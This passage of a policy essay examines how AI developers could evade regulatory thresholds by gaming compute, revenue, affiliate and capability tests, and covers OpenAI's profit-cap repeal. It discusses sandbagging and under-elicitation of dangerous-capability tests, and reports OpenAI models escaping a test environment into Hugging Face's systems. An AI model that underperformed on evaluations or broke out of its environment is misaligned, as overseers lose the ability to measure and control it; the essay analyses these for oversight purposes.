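This objection is strong against a threshold of 10²⁵ operations alone. At the chip prices in earlier examples, that much training costs about $8m, which many startups can afford. The revenue and spending tests would resolve most of the problem, provided the bill includes them. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, described the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).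 Based on the framework's scope, Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026) counts only five companies that would qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

Sacks is partly right to say "eventually", because a successful startup will at some point pass $500m in revenue, and by then it will very likely have trained a model above 10²⁵ operations. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, also expects the bill to favour established companies, since a newcomer that crossed the threshold would have to start paying for safety staff, outside evaluations and regular reports all at once. But a company with $500m in AI revenue is hardly a small developer, and it could anticipate crossing the threshold and prepare.

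The lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations would also make the compute test much harder to game. Firm A can get below 10²⁶ by cutting its training compute by just over a sixth. To get below 10²⁵, it would have to cut more than 90%, and even a tenfold saving from distillation would leave it at 1.2×10²⁵. To avoid meeting the compute test, a large developer would probably have to combine distillation with moving a lot of computing from training models to running them. Otherwise, it would have to meet neither the revenue test nor the spending test.

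Those tests can miss a laboratory with low sales. At the same prices, training a model on the scale of today's leading models, using 10²⁷ operations, costs about $830m. A laboratory that spent $900m a year on development and earned less than $500m from AI could train one and owe nothing under the framework. Few laboratories could do this at present, because only about $70m would be left for staff, data and experiments, but more could as computing gets cheaper.

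## Capability thresholds and the tests behind them

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop, so it could cover that $900m laboratory regardless of its sales or spending. Capability tests check for dangerous abilities directly instead of using training compute as a proxy, so a small distilled model that could help design a weapon would cross the threshold just as a huge one would. The weakness is that the developer usually designs the test, runs it and decides what the result means.

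### The parts of a threshold

A complete threshold has a named ability, a test, a cut-off and a required response. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, while one at Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. The model can either find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

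This definition contains no test score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company used both benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and trials run by experts to judge whether its Astra model had reached Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish but lets them decide what those frameworks contain. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes the law as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

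The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, requires more. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must define its own tiers of risk, say what safeguards each tier needs, and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. It must also run light tests throughout development and a full assessment before release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from 2 August 2026 the European Commission can demand information, access to a model or a recall.

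### Why a dangerous model can score low

Some low scores are due to chance. Suppose the cut-off is 10 out of 20 hacking tasks, and Firm A's new model would solve 60% of such tasks on average. It would still fall short of the cut-off about one time in eight. With 200 tasks and a cut-off of 100, it would fall short less than one time in 500.

A test of 20 tasks is realistic. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark called ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Contamination raises scores, so errors do not always favour the developer. But a developer can exploit honest errors by choosing which results to report. If Firm A tests its model on three different sets of 20 tasks and reports only the lowest score, the chance of a reported score below ten rises to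 about one in three.

A low score can also come from under-elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that fails to bring out what it can do. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. With one attempt at each of 20 tasks, it will solve about one, and with 50 attempts at each, about 18. A criminal who can see whether a break-in has worked will keep trying, so the 50-attempt score is a better guide to the danger, but it costs up to 50 times as much. A team with a launch date next week might settle for the one-attempt score without meaning to deceive anyone.

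Under-elicitation is probably the easiest way to game a capability threshold, because a firm can lower a model's score just by limiting the test, without falsifying any results. For example, it can allow few attempts or prevent the model from running the code it writes.

Sandbagging takes more effort. A developer could train a model to do badly on dangerous tasks, and auditors might not notice. In the first phase of an exercise described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors misjudged all but one of the models they examined. A model might also underperform without being trained to, and Anthropic warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

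### Volkswagen's test mode

A developer could sandbag a capability test in much the same way that Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. Software in its diesel cars detected the official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully ran the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test more carefully would not have exposed the cheating, because the cars did pass it.

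Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, and published their results in 2014. California and federal regulators then ran more tests and pressed the company for an explanation. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, after the regulators threatened not to approve its cars for the following year.

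Anyone can road-test a car, but an equivalent test of an AI model's dangerous capabilities would need the developer's cooperation or a law that compelled it. Outsiders can buy access to a released model, but the developer will have trained that version to refuse dangerous requests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, so an outsider would mostly be measuring refusals. Outsiders cannot buy access to a model that a developer keeps for its own staff.

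Emissions limits are numbers, so Volkswagen had little left to argue about once regulators trusted the road results. In the AI disputes of 2026, critics and developers mostly disagreed about what the thresholds meant, and nobody accused a developer of training a model to fail a test.

### What the developer decides

A developer must first choose which version of the model to test. A version from halfway through training may be much weaker than the one the developer releases, and a version with safeguards will appear weaker than one without them. OpenAI's published Astra scores came from the version with the wider access it plans to provide for defensive security work, not the default product. Testing that version was the better choice because safeguards can fail.

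Some models may escape formal assessment because the company doesn't release them. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026). Its processes cover released models, but they cover internal models only in some cases. The older Preparedness Framework covers unreleased models more broadly because its Critical level applies during development.

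The developer also decides how much to spend on testing, though more spending doesn't always produce a clear result. Anthropic (2026) writes that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end.

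Vague wording gives the developer further room for interpretation. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks. The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 because it had apparently released the model without the safeguards against deception and sabotage that its framework required at that level.

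OpenAI replied that a model needs those safeguards only if it combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law. It also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, though it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

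OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on the hacking risk before it had proof. But it was not as cautious about autonomy, where it also lacked a definitive test, so the extra safeguards never applied.

A more serious dispute followed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of the website Hugging Face. Several safety experts thought this met the definition of Critical (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It replied that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers, but did not say whether the models met the definition.

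Johnston thought that on a plain reading they did, but that the phrase "of all severity levels" gave OpenAI some room to argue otherwise, because the models might not have used the most severe kind of flaw. That argument applies only to the first of the two conditions, since the second doesn't mention severity. OpenAI could still dispute the second by questioning whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target. In August OpenAI said it had assessed Sol at High. In September it said that Astra, which had no part in the breach, was the first model it was designating as Critical, so it had not given the unreleased model that label.

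OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Numerical thresholds reduce this kind of argument but don't end it. One of Anthropic's thresholds applies if AI progress doubles in speed and the company finds it plausible that automated research is largely responsible. Anthropic gives an example in which models normally improve ninefold in a year, measured by a combination of computing and efficiency. Progress at double speed would then mean an 81-fold improvement in a year. A 60-fold improvement would fall short of that, but it would have been enough if Anthropic had put the normal rate at sevenfold, because the cut-off would then have been 49-fold. Anthropic's November warning to investors concerned a definition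 of this kind.

People inside the company settle these questions. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

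### Changing the framework

A developer that doesn't want to meet the obligations a threshold would trigger can rewrite the policy that sets it. Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it divided its policy into steps it would take regardless and recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. By July it had issued four more versions.

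Anthropic's reasons were that its thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected, governments had done little, and one company might not be able to meet the highest requirements alone. It also said that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It could have defined the higher safeguards so they were easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

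In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, thought that on balance it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it wouldn't follow in practice. That seems right as a judgement of Anthropic's conduct, but it is less comforting for anyone who was relying on the old promise, which Anthropic withdrew before any model had reached the levels where it would have been hardest to keep.

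OpenAI announced its own revision on 18 August, 11 days after saying that Astra might be Critical. The timing looks suspicious, though OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes tighter monitoring and security, and says the new approach will build on the existing framework. Outsiders can't judge the revision until they can compare the old and new frameworks. The EU code helps by requiring a developer to record how and why it changed its framework. The advocacy group ARI would go further by having federal minimum standards for frameworks, which regulators could not relax if doing so would expose the public to more risk.

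### Reasons not to look, and reasons to boast

A developer can avoid a bad result by not running the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law triggered by dangerous properties would create "perverse incentives" for developers to avoid investigating or disclosing those properties. They think this would be especially harmful because the public depends on the same developers for most of what it knows about the risks.

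Suppose a thorough test costs Firm A $5m and has a 30% chance of finding a dangerous ability, which would delay the model's release at a cost of $500m. Testing then costs $155m on average, while skipping the test costs nothing unless the model does harm or a regulator finds out.

The law could instead presume that an untested model is above the threshold. Firm A would then be certain to lose $500m if it didn't test, so it would run the test. But it would still save $500m if the score fell below the threshold, so it would have an incentive to test as lightly as the rules allowed.

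Developers also have a strong reason to show that their models are capable, because customers and investors pay for capability. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced its High rating on social media. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduces Astra as the company's most capable broadly deployed model and mentions its Critical rating in the next sentence. A firm that has told investors its model can break into a well-defended browser will find it awkward to deny this to a regulator.

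This pressure is uneven. Security companies will pay for a model that finds flaws, but few legitimate customers want one that can help make a biological weapon. The pressure is also weaker for internal models, which have no customers. And a firm can praise a model without conceding that it has reached a threshold, as OpenAI did when it described an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as "very capable" in cybersecurity but below the High threshold.

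A firm could allow its model many attempts and the best tools in a test for its advertising, but only one attempt and no tools in a test for its safety report. A regulator could forbid this by requiring the safety test to use at least as much effort as any test the firm cites to customers or investors.

### Better tests and earlier triggers

ARI proposes that government examiners test models against the thresholds in each developer's own framework and also inspect its safety practices. A test can show that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing, while an inspection can show that the developer never ran the test. Private verifiers might later take over some of this work. In the final phase, the developer would choose one verifier for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. The government's verifier matters more, because one that hopes to be rehired by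 the developer has a reason to be lenient.

Examiners can do little with a vague threshold, so ARI would also have developers define their thresholds by a model's behaviour or test results. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review in some circumstances, but Anthropic appoints the reviewers, who mainly assess its published reasoning about risk. Their review could expose a bad argument, but probably not a test that was too easy.

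Standards for elicitation would make under-testing harder to excuse. The EU code says developers should consider the other software and computing power a model will have in use. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a template framework with sections on qualified testing teams and adequate resources. A useful rule would require developers to report how a model's score changes with testing effort. A model with a 5% chance of solving each task per attempt solves 5% of tasks after one attempt, 40% after ten and 92% after 50. If the score is still rising when the testing budget runs out, the developer has not found the model's limit and shouldn't report the last score as that limit.

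Developers can also act at a lower score than the one they consider dangerous. The EU code requires a safety margin that allows for gaps in testing, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. If Firm A must add safeguards at six tasks out of 20 instead of ten, the chance of missing the model that can solve 60% falls from one in eight to about one in 600. But a model that can solve only 30% would trigger the safeguards 58% of the time instead of 5%. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how much the safeguards cost and how bad a miss would be.

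In practice, the two largest independent developers have gone further and treated some thresholds as met because they couldn't show that they weren't. Anthropic says it has applied the relevant safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra, and paused any work on the model that was not done under stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. If it had waited for confirmation, those controls would have come more than three weeks later.

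Precaution of this kind is easiest when the required response is not too burdensome. Anthropic could apply its existing safeguards without undue burden, but it withdrew its commitment to the higher ones partly because it might be unable to meet them. If every doubtful result meant stopping development, a developer would have a strong reason to interpret doubtful results in its own favour. A law could require a modest response to doubt, such as notifying the regulator and giving outside testers access to the model without its safeguards. It could then require a halt only if those testers confirmed the danger or the developer refused them access.

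## Which companies are counted together

Revenue and spending thresholds apply to a developer, which may be one company or a group of fifty, whereas a capability threshold applies to a model regardless of who owns it. Suppose Firm A's parent company spent $5bn on AI development over three years, and a laboratory it owns spent $6bn. Their combined $11bn passes the $10bn spending threshold for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, but neither company would reach it if they were counted separately, even though the researchers, chips and models would be the same.

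### Four tests

Majority ownership is the easiest test to apply. Under this test, two companies count as one if the first holds more than half the votes in the second. But a parent company can easily avoid it by selling 51% of its laboratory's votes to thousands of small investors. The parent will probably still win every vote with its remaining 49%, because many small shareholders never vote.

A test of actual control depends on who makes the decisions. American securities rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether that power comes from shares, a contract or anything else. The parent with 49% would probably still count. But a regulator has to read contracts and board minutes to apply the test, and the developer can dispute what they show.

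Auditors already decide which companies belong in a group's consolidated accounts. Under international rules, a parent includes a company if it has power over the company's main activities, shares in its gains and losses, and can use that power to affect them. Under American rules, the first test is whether votes really control the company. If they don't, for example because its owners have put in too little money, whoever directs its main activities and has a large stake in its results must include it. For other companies, the test is a majority of votes. An investor with 20% to 50% of the votes usually records its share of the company's profit and none of its revenue.

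Relying on the accounts saves the regulator work, but firms also design structures around accounting rules. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, kept debts off its accounts by placing them in partnerships. The rules at the time let a company leave such a partnership out of its accounts if outsiders supplied at least 3% of the partnership's capital, and at least one of Enron's partnerships didn't meet even that requirement.

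Casper and colleagues instead define a developer as whoever creates the model, and treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. This definition covers companies that share no owners, which the other tests would miss.

The tests often give different results. This table covers links between a large company and a laboratory. The "Ball's draft" column uses the definition of control in Dean Ball's draft federal statute. Ball and a co-author proposed regulating companies instead of models.

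| The large company's link with the laboratory | Majority of votes | Ball's draft | Consolidated accounts | Formal partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% of votes, the rest widely scattered | No | Yes | Depends on the country's rules | Only for a joint project |
| 26% of votes and the right to appoint most directors | No | Yes | Probably | Only for a joint project |
| 24% of votes and a contract to supply all its computing | No | Only if its influence is controlling | Only if the contract gives it enough power | Only for a joint project |
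| Half of a joint venture, with a rival owning the rest | No | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| No shares, but an agreement to train a model together | No | Probably not | No | Yes |

The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) counts a company as controlling another if it has 25% or more of the votes, can appoint a majority of the governing body, or otherwise exercises a controlling influence. The first two conditions settle clear cases quickly, and the third covers arrangements the drafter did not foresee.

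### What the laws say

California's definition of an affiliate, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covers control exercised "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same words. None of the three defines control. A court would probably borrow a meaning from another area of law, and a developer can't be sure which area.

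All three laws add up affiliates' revenue, but not their training compute. California's law defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose one Firm A subsidiary uses 0.9×10²⁶ operations for the main training run and another uses 0.3×10²⁶ for later training. The model's total training compute is above the threshold, but on a literal reading neither subsidiary used that much, so neither is a frontier developer, regardless of the group's revenue.

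New York and Illinois handle this case better, because they define a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Two subsidiaries that carry out one training plan should fit that description. California's definitions contain no such phrase, although a court there could reasonably decide that the parent used all the computing, because it ordered and paid for both stages. The three states' definitions could therefore lead to different results here, although Latham & Watkins calls them materially identical.

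The July FRONTIER Act has a stranger gap, because its definition of an affiliate may leave out companies that are owned directly. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines an affiliate as an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", or that is controlled by or under common control with another "through such intermediary". If Firm A's parent owns the laboratory through a holding company, the laboratory is plainly an affiliate of the parent. But if the parent owns the laboratory directly, there is no intermediary, so the bill, read literally, would count the parent's $5bn and the laboratory's $6bn separately, and neither company would reach the top tier.

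A court would probably reject that reading, since it would cover complicated groups and miss the simplest kind. But a developer facing penalties of up to $1m a day would have good reason to argue for it. The drafters may have accidentally dropped the words "directly or indirectly" while shortening the states' formula. Restoring them would solve the problem, and the bill's sponsors are rewriting the text anyway.

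### Splitting, selling and holding back

A group gains nothing by dividing its research among subsidiaries if the affiliate rule is properly worded. Dividing the research between companies with different owners is more likely to work. For example, one laboratory could train a model to 0.9×10²⁶ operations and publish the weights, and a second could download them and finish the training with another 0.3×10²⁶. Casper and colleagues would count both stages if the laboratories had a formal agreement. Without one, the second laboratory has used a free model and counts only its own 0.3×10²⁶ operations. Two companies that understood each other well might not need a written agreement, but each would have to trust the other with a great deal of money, and any competitor could also download the partly trained model.

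A spin-off gives a company's shareholders separate shares in part of its business. If Firm A spins off its laboratory and the founders hold most of the votes in both companies, the two remain under common control. If ownership is spread so widely that nobody controls either company, they stop being affiliates, even though they start with the same owners. Firm A could keep exclusive rights to sell the laboratory's models, so its customers would notice no difference.

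The spin-off might also erase the laboratory's spending record. The FRONTIER Act's spending measure covers the previous 36 months, and its definitions do not specify whether a new company inherits the old one's spending. If it doesn't, a laboratory that spends $3bn a year would never reach $10bn, because it would spend only $9bn in any 36-month period. A successor rule could prevent this by assigning the spending record to whichever company takes the staff and models.

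Selling a finished model creates a different gap, because California's law covers people who have trained a frontier model and its definitions don't mention buyers. A separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would make the buyer the developer if it receives full intellectual property rights and the seller keeps none. But an unrelated buyer with $10m in revenue would owe only the lighter duties. An earlier version of New York's law dealt with this by treating such a buyer as a "large developer", according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*. That rule would not have applied if the seller kept any rights in the model, and it does not appear in the amended law's definitions or exceptions.

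An investor may also gain influence over a company without controlling it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent more than a year examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested about $13bn. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's policy but did not control it. The finding shows that a company can provide most of a laboratory's money and computing without controlling it, though this does not suggest that Microsoft chose its stake to avoid an AI law.

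A fixed percentage makes the threshold clearer but also easier to stay under. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the shares. If those shares carried ordinary votes, the two companies would have been affiliates under Ball's 25% rule, but Microsoft could have ended that by selling a little over two percentage points. Issuing new shares to other investors could have the same effect unintentionally. Whether the companies were still counted together would then depend on the controlling-influence condition.

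New York and Illinois will learn about some of these stakes. Both require a large frontier developer to disclose everyone who owns 5% or more of it if the company or its ultimate parent is privately held, but only owners of 50% or more if it is publicly traded. Securities law narrows that difference, because anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed American company's voting shares generally has to disclose it. A bigger weakness is that only large frontier developers have to file, so a laboratory that appears small because the state doesn't know about its affiliate files nothing.

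It can be hard to decide whose revenue to count for a joint venture, because it may have no controlling owner. Suppose two companies with revenue of $300m each own half of a laboratory that has trained a frontier model and sells nothing. If both owners count as controlling it, the total is $600m and the laboratory is a large frontier developer under California law. If neither does, because each can block the other, the total is zero. Ball's 25% condition would count both owners. In the New York and Illinois definitions, a "person" can be a joint venture, so the venture itself can be a developer, but that doesn't settle whether its owners' revenue counts.

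Moving the headquarters achieves less than any of these. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a developer that moves to Texas or Singapore is still covered unless it stops serving customers in the state. A laboratory that only uses its models internally could avoid the law by keeping its staff and computers outside New York. The FRONTIER Act reaches further because it covers entities operating in interstate or foreign commerce.

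### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

In 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google each obtained staff and technology from an AI start-up without buying the company. In March, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, and licensed its models. Press reports put the total payment at about $650m. In June, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and many of its staff, and licensed its technology. In August, Google rehired the two founders of Character.AI and licensed its models in a deal that the Wall Street Journal valued at $2.7bn. All three start-ups continued to exist as separate companies.

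Regulators had to decide whether deals like these were mergers. In September 2024, the CMA found that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team, together with the know-how it brought, counted as a merger under British law. It cleared the deal because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger in substance, but Inflection's sales were too low for it to need the Commission's approval. Seven countries had asked the Commission to review it anyway, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's top court limited the Commission's power to accept them. Germany's competition authority said that such a deal could be a merger, but found that it lacked jurisdiction because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

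The American inquiries were less conclusive. News reports said that the Federal Trade Commission had asked Amazon about the Adept deal and that the Justice Department was examining Google's agreement with Character.AI. These reports describe inquiries, not findings, so they do not show that the companies evaded merger law.

These deals would have made little difference to the AI safety triggers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google were already far above every revenue threshold, and any models their new employees train count as the companies' own. The European outcome is more worrying, because regulators agreed on the substance of the deal but still could not act on it. A revenue threshold prevented them, and a young laboratory with valuable researchers and few sales will usually fall below it.

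Benefit-sharing contracts are much easier to avoid, because they bind only the companies that sign them. Suppose a laboratory has signed the Windfall Clause, and a larger company that has not signed hires its researchers and licenses its models. If the larger company then makes the enormous profit that the laboratory would have had to share, it owes nothing. This can happen without the two ever being affiliates or anyone breaking the contract. A careful contract would bar the laboratory from licensing its main technology to anyone who had not made the same promise, but it could not stop the researchers from leaving. In California, agreements not to work for a competitor are generally void, so researchers there could join the larger company immediately.

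### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made one of the best-known benefit-sharing promises among AI companies, and later dropped it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it needed far more money than donors would give, so it created a subsidiary that could take investment but limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later ones. Everything above those limits would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the subsidiary.

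An investor who put in $10m could therefore receive up to $1bn. The cap was a kink, because the share of returns that investors had to give up rose from zero to 100% at that point. It was also harder to manipulate than a measure based on reported profit, because OpenAI could not change how much an investor had already received by writing off its chips over fewer years or overpaying a supplier. OpenAI could still delay the point at which investors reached the cap by reinvesting money instead of paying it out to them. No investor had reached a cap by the time OpenAI abolished them.

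The threshold itself was less secure. Press reports in 2023 said the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 620 times after ten years, and an investment growing by less than 20% a year would fall further below its cap every year.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would have received shares but given up control. OpenAI said it now needed to raise money on a scale at which investors wanted conventional equity. Some had made this a condition of their investment. SoftBank, the lead investor in a $40bn funding round, could reduce its contribution if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

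Former employees, legal scholars and others signed an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to stop the plan. Attorneys general are responsible for protecting charitable assets. The signatories argued that profit above the caps and control of the company both belonged to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity, and that the plan would give them to investors.

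In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to leave its nonprofit in control but still planned to remove the cap on investors' profits. Sam Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one AI developer might dominate, but no longer did now that there were many. The company also argued that ordinary shares would let it raise the money its mission required and would make the nonprofit very rich.

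The new structure took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth around $130bn, and a warrant that would give it more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. It also appoints and can remove the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's signed an agreement with OpenAI. Their conditions require directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. OpenAI also promised California that it would stay in the state.

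Whether the foundation gained or lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose that the caps on all its investors' returns had added up to $500bn, and that the nonprofit would have received nothing until investors had been paid in full. This table excludes the warrant and any later dilution of the foundation's stake.

| Total eventually paid out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
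|---|---|---|
| $400bn | Nothing | $104bn |
| $676bn | $176bn | $176bn |
| $2tn | $1.5tn | $520bn |

The $500bn figure is invented, but any set of caps produces the same pattern. The shares are worth more if OpenAI is a very successful company, and much less if it becomes the kind of company the cap was designed for. Critics are right that the change gave up the most in the scenario that matters most for sharing the gains from AI. OpenAI can fairly answer that a claim on trillions of dollars is worth little if the company can't raise the money to earn them.

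It seems fairest to describe OpenAI's removal of the caps as repeal with compensation. It was not gaming in the strict sense, because OpenAI did not hold down the amount that investors received in order to stay below the caps. It was not quite a renegotiation either, because the people who were supposed to benefit had no say, and nearly all of the directors who represented the nonprofit also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general came closest to an independent party on the other side, and they won real concessions on control and safety. The repeal resembles Anthropic's withdrawal of its strictest safety commitments, because both developers changed a promise before they had to keep it.

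### Would anyone notice?

Ball and Ramakrishnan expected evasion by so few firms to be obvious, and the events of 2024 and 2025 mostly support this view. Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff was widely noticed, and two attorneys general and the world's press watched OpenAI restructure. An informal understanding between two laboratories would be harder to detect, as would an investor's influence if it came from the details of a computing contract.

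Ball and Ramakrishnan also rely on existing legal remedies, which differ a lot in strength. Veil piercing lets a court disregard the separation between a company and its owner, and courts use it sparingly. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case they cite, a pedestrian hit by a taxi sued a man who had allegedly divided his fleet among ten companies, each with little insurance. The state's highest court held that dividing the fleet was not enough to make him personally liable, though it distinguished this from a claim that the companies were really one business. Substantive consolidation, which pools the assets and debts of related companies in bankruptcy, is also rare, and a federal appeals court refused to allow it in the case they cite, *In re Owens Corning* (2005).

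Their labour-law example is much closer to an AI threshold. The integrated-enterprise test depends on whether companies share operations, management, ownership and control of labour relations. In 1965, the US Supreme Court used it to treat a group of broadcasting companies as a single employer, so their combined revenue brought them within the federal labour board's jurisdiction. A regulator would have a workable test for an AI laboratory split into several companies if control of training runs replaced control of labour relations.

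Banking law goes further by putting the test in the statute, with essentially the same three conditions as Ball's draft: 25% of a class of voting shares, control over the election of most directors, or a controlling influence. Since 2020, the Federal Reserve has also presumed control at stakes well below 25% when the investor has enough board seats or business dealings with the bank. A similar rule for AI could presume control when an investor with 15% of a laboratory also supplies most of its computing, unless the two companies prove otherwise.

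None of these remedies would have restored OpenAI's profit cap, because they determine which companies are counted together and OpenAI was not hiding a company. They would also have done little about the Inflection deal, which left Inflection independent. An affiliate rule works against a developer that splits into several companies under the same people's control. It should be paired with a successor rule for cases in which the people and technology move to another company but the legal obligations do not.

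Broad rules also cause problems, because they can group companies that have little to do with each other. If a fund owns 25% of a small laboratory and 25% of a supermarket chain, Ball's definition makes all three affiliates, and a laboratory with $20m in sales could become a large frontier developer because the supermarket's sales are added to its own. That matters less for safety duties, since they apply only if the laboratory has also trained a frontier model. A benefit-sharing scheme that added up profits in the same way would charge the laboratory for money it had never received, so such a scheme should count only the companies that the developer controls or that share in the profit from its models.

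## Royalties, milestone payments and ownership stakes

Anyone with a claim on an AI developer's profit has to rely on accounts the developer prepares. Screenwriters, governments that own mineral rights and people who have sold their companies have long been in the same position, and some have learned to ask for something other than profit.

### Net profit in Hollywood

Paramount's comedy *Coming to America* sold more than $300m in tickets and brought the studio more than $150m. A court found that the film was based on a story by the columnist Art Buchwald. He and the producer Alain Bernheim had a 1983 contract for at least 19% of any net profit. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Paramount said the film had no net profit after deducting overhead, interest and distribution.

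An invented film with the same revenue can end up in the same place:

| Item | $m |
|---|---|
| Studio's revenue from the film | 150 |
| Distribution fee, a third of revenue | −50 |
| Copies and advertising | −35 |
| Production | −40 |
| Overhead, 15% of production | −6 |
| Interest | −6 |
| The star's 10% of revenue | −15 |
| Net profit | −2 |

The studio charges the distribution fee and the overhead to the film and keeps the money. If it charges $56m for them but the work costs it only $20m, it has made $34m on a film that officially lost $2m. An AI developer could do the same by writing a fixed charge for its group's computing into a contract's definition of profit. It would not have to break the contract or mislead an auditor.

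Buchwald and Bernheim argued that writers had to take such terms or leave them, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). In December 1990 the judge held that several of the terms were unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. In 1992 he awarded the pair $900,000 of the $5m they had sued for.

Eddie Murphy, the film's star, had a much better contract, which gave him a salary of $8m and 15% of the film rentals, the part of ticket sales that cinemas pass on to the studio. The Los Angeles Times' *Murphy Movie Made Millions But Stayed in Red, Studio Ledgers Say* reports that the studio had paid his company more than $13m while the holders of net profit shares got nothing. Paramount's deductions could not reduce his share, which was itself counted as a cost of the film.

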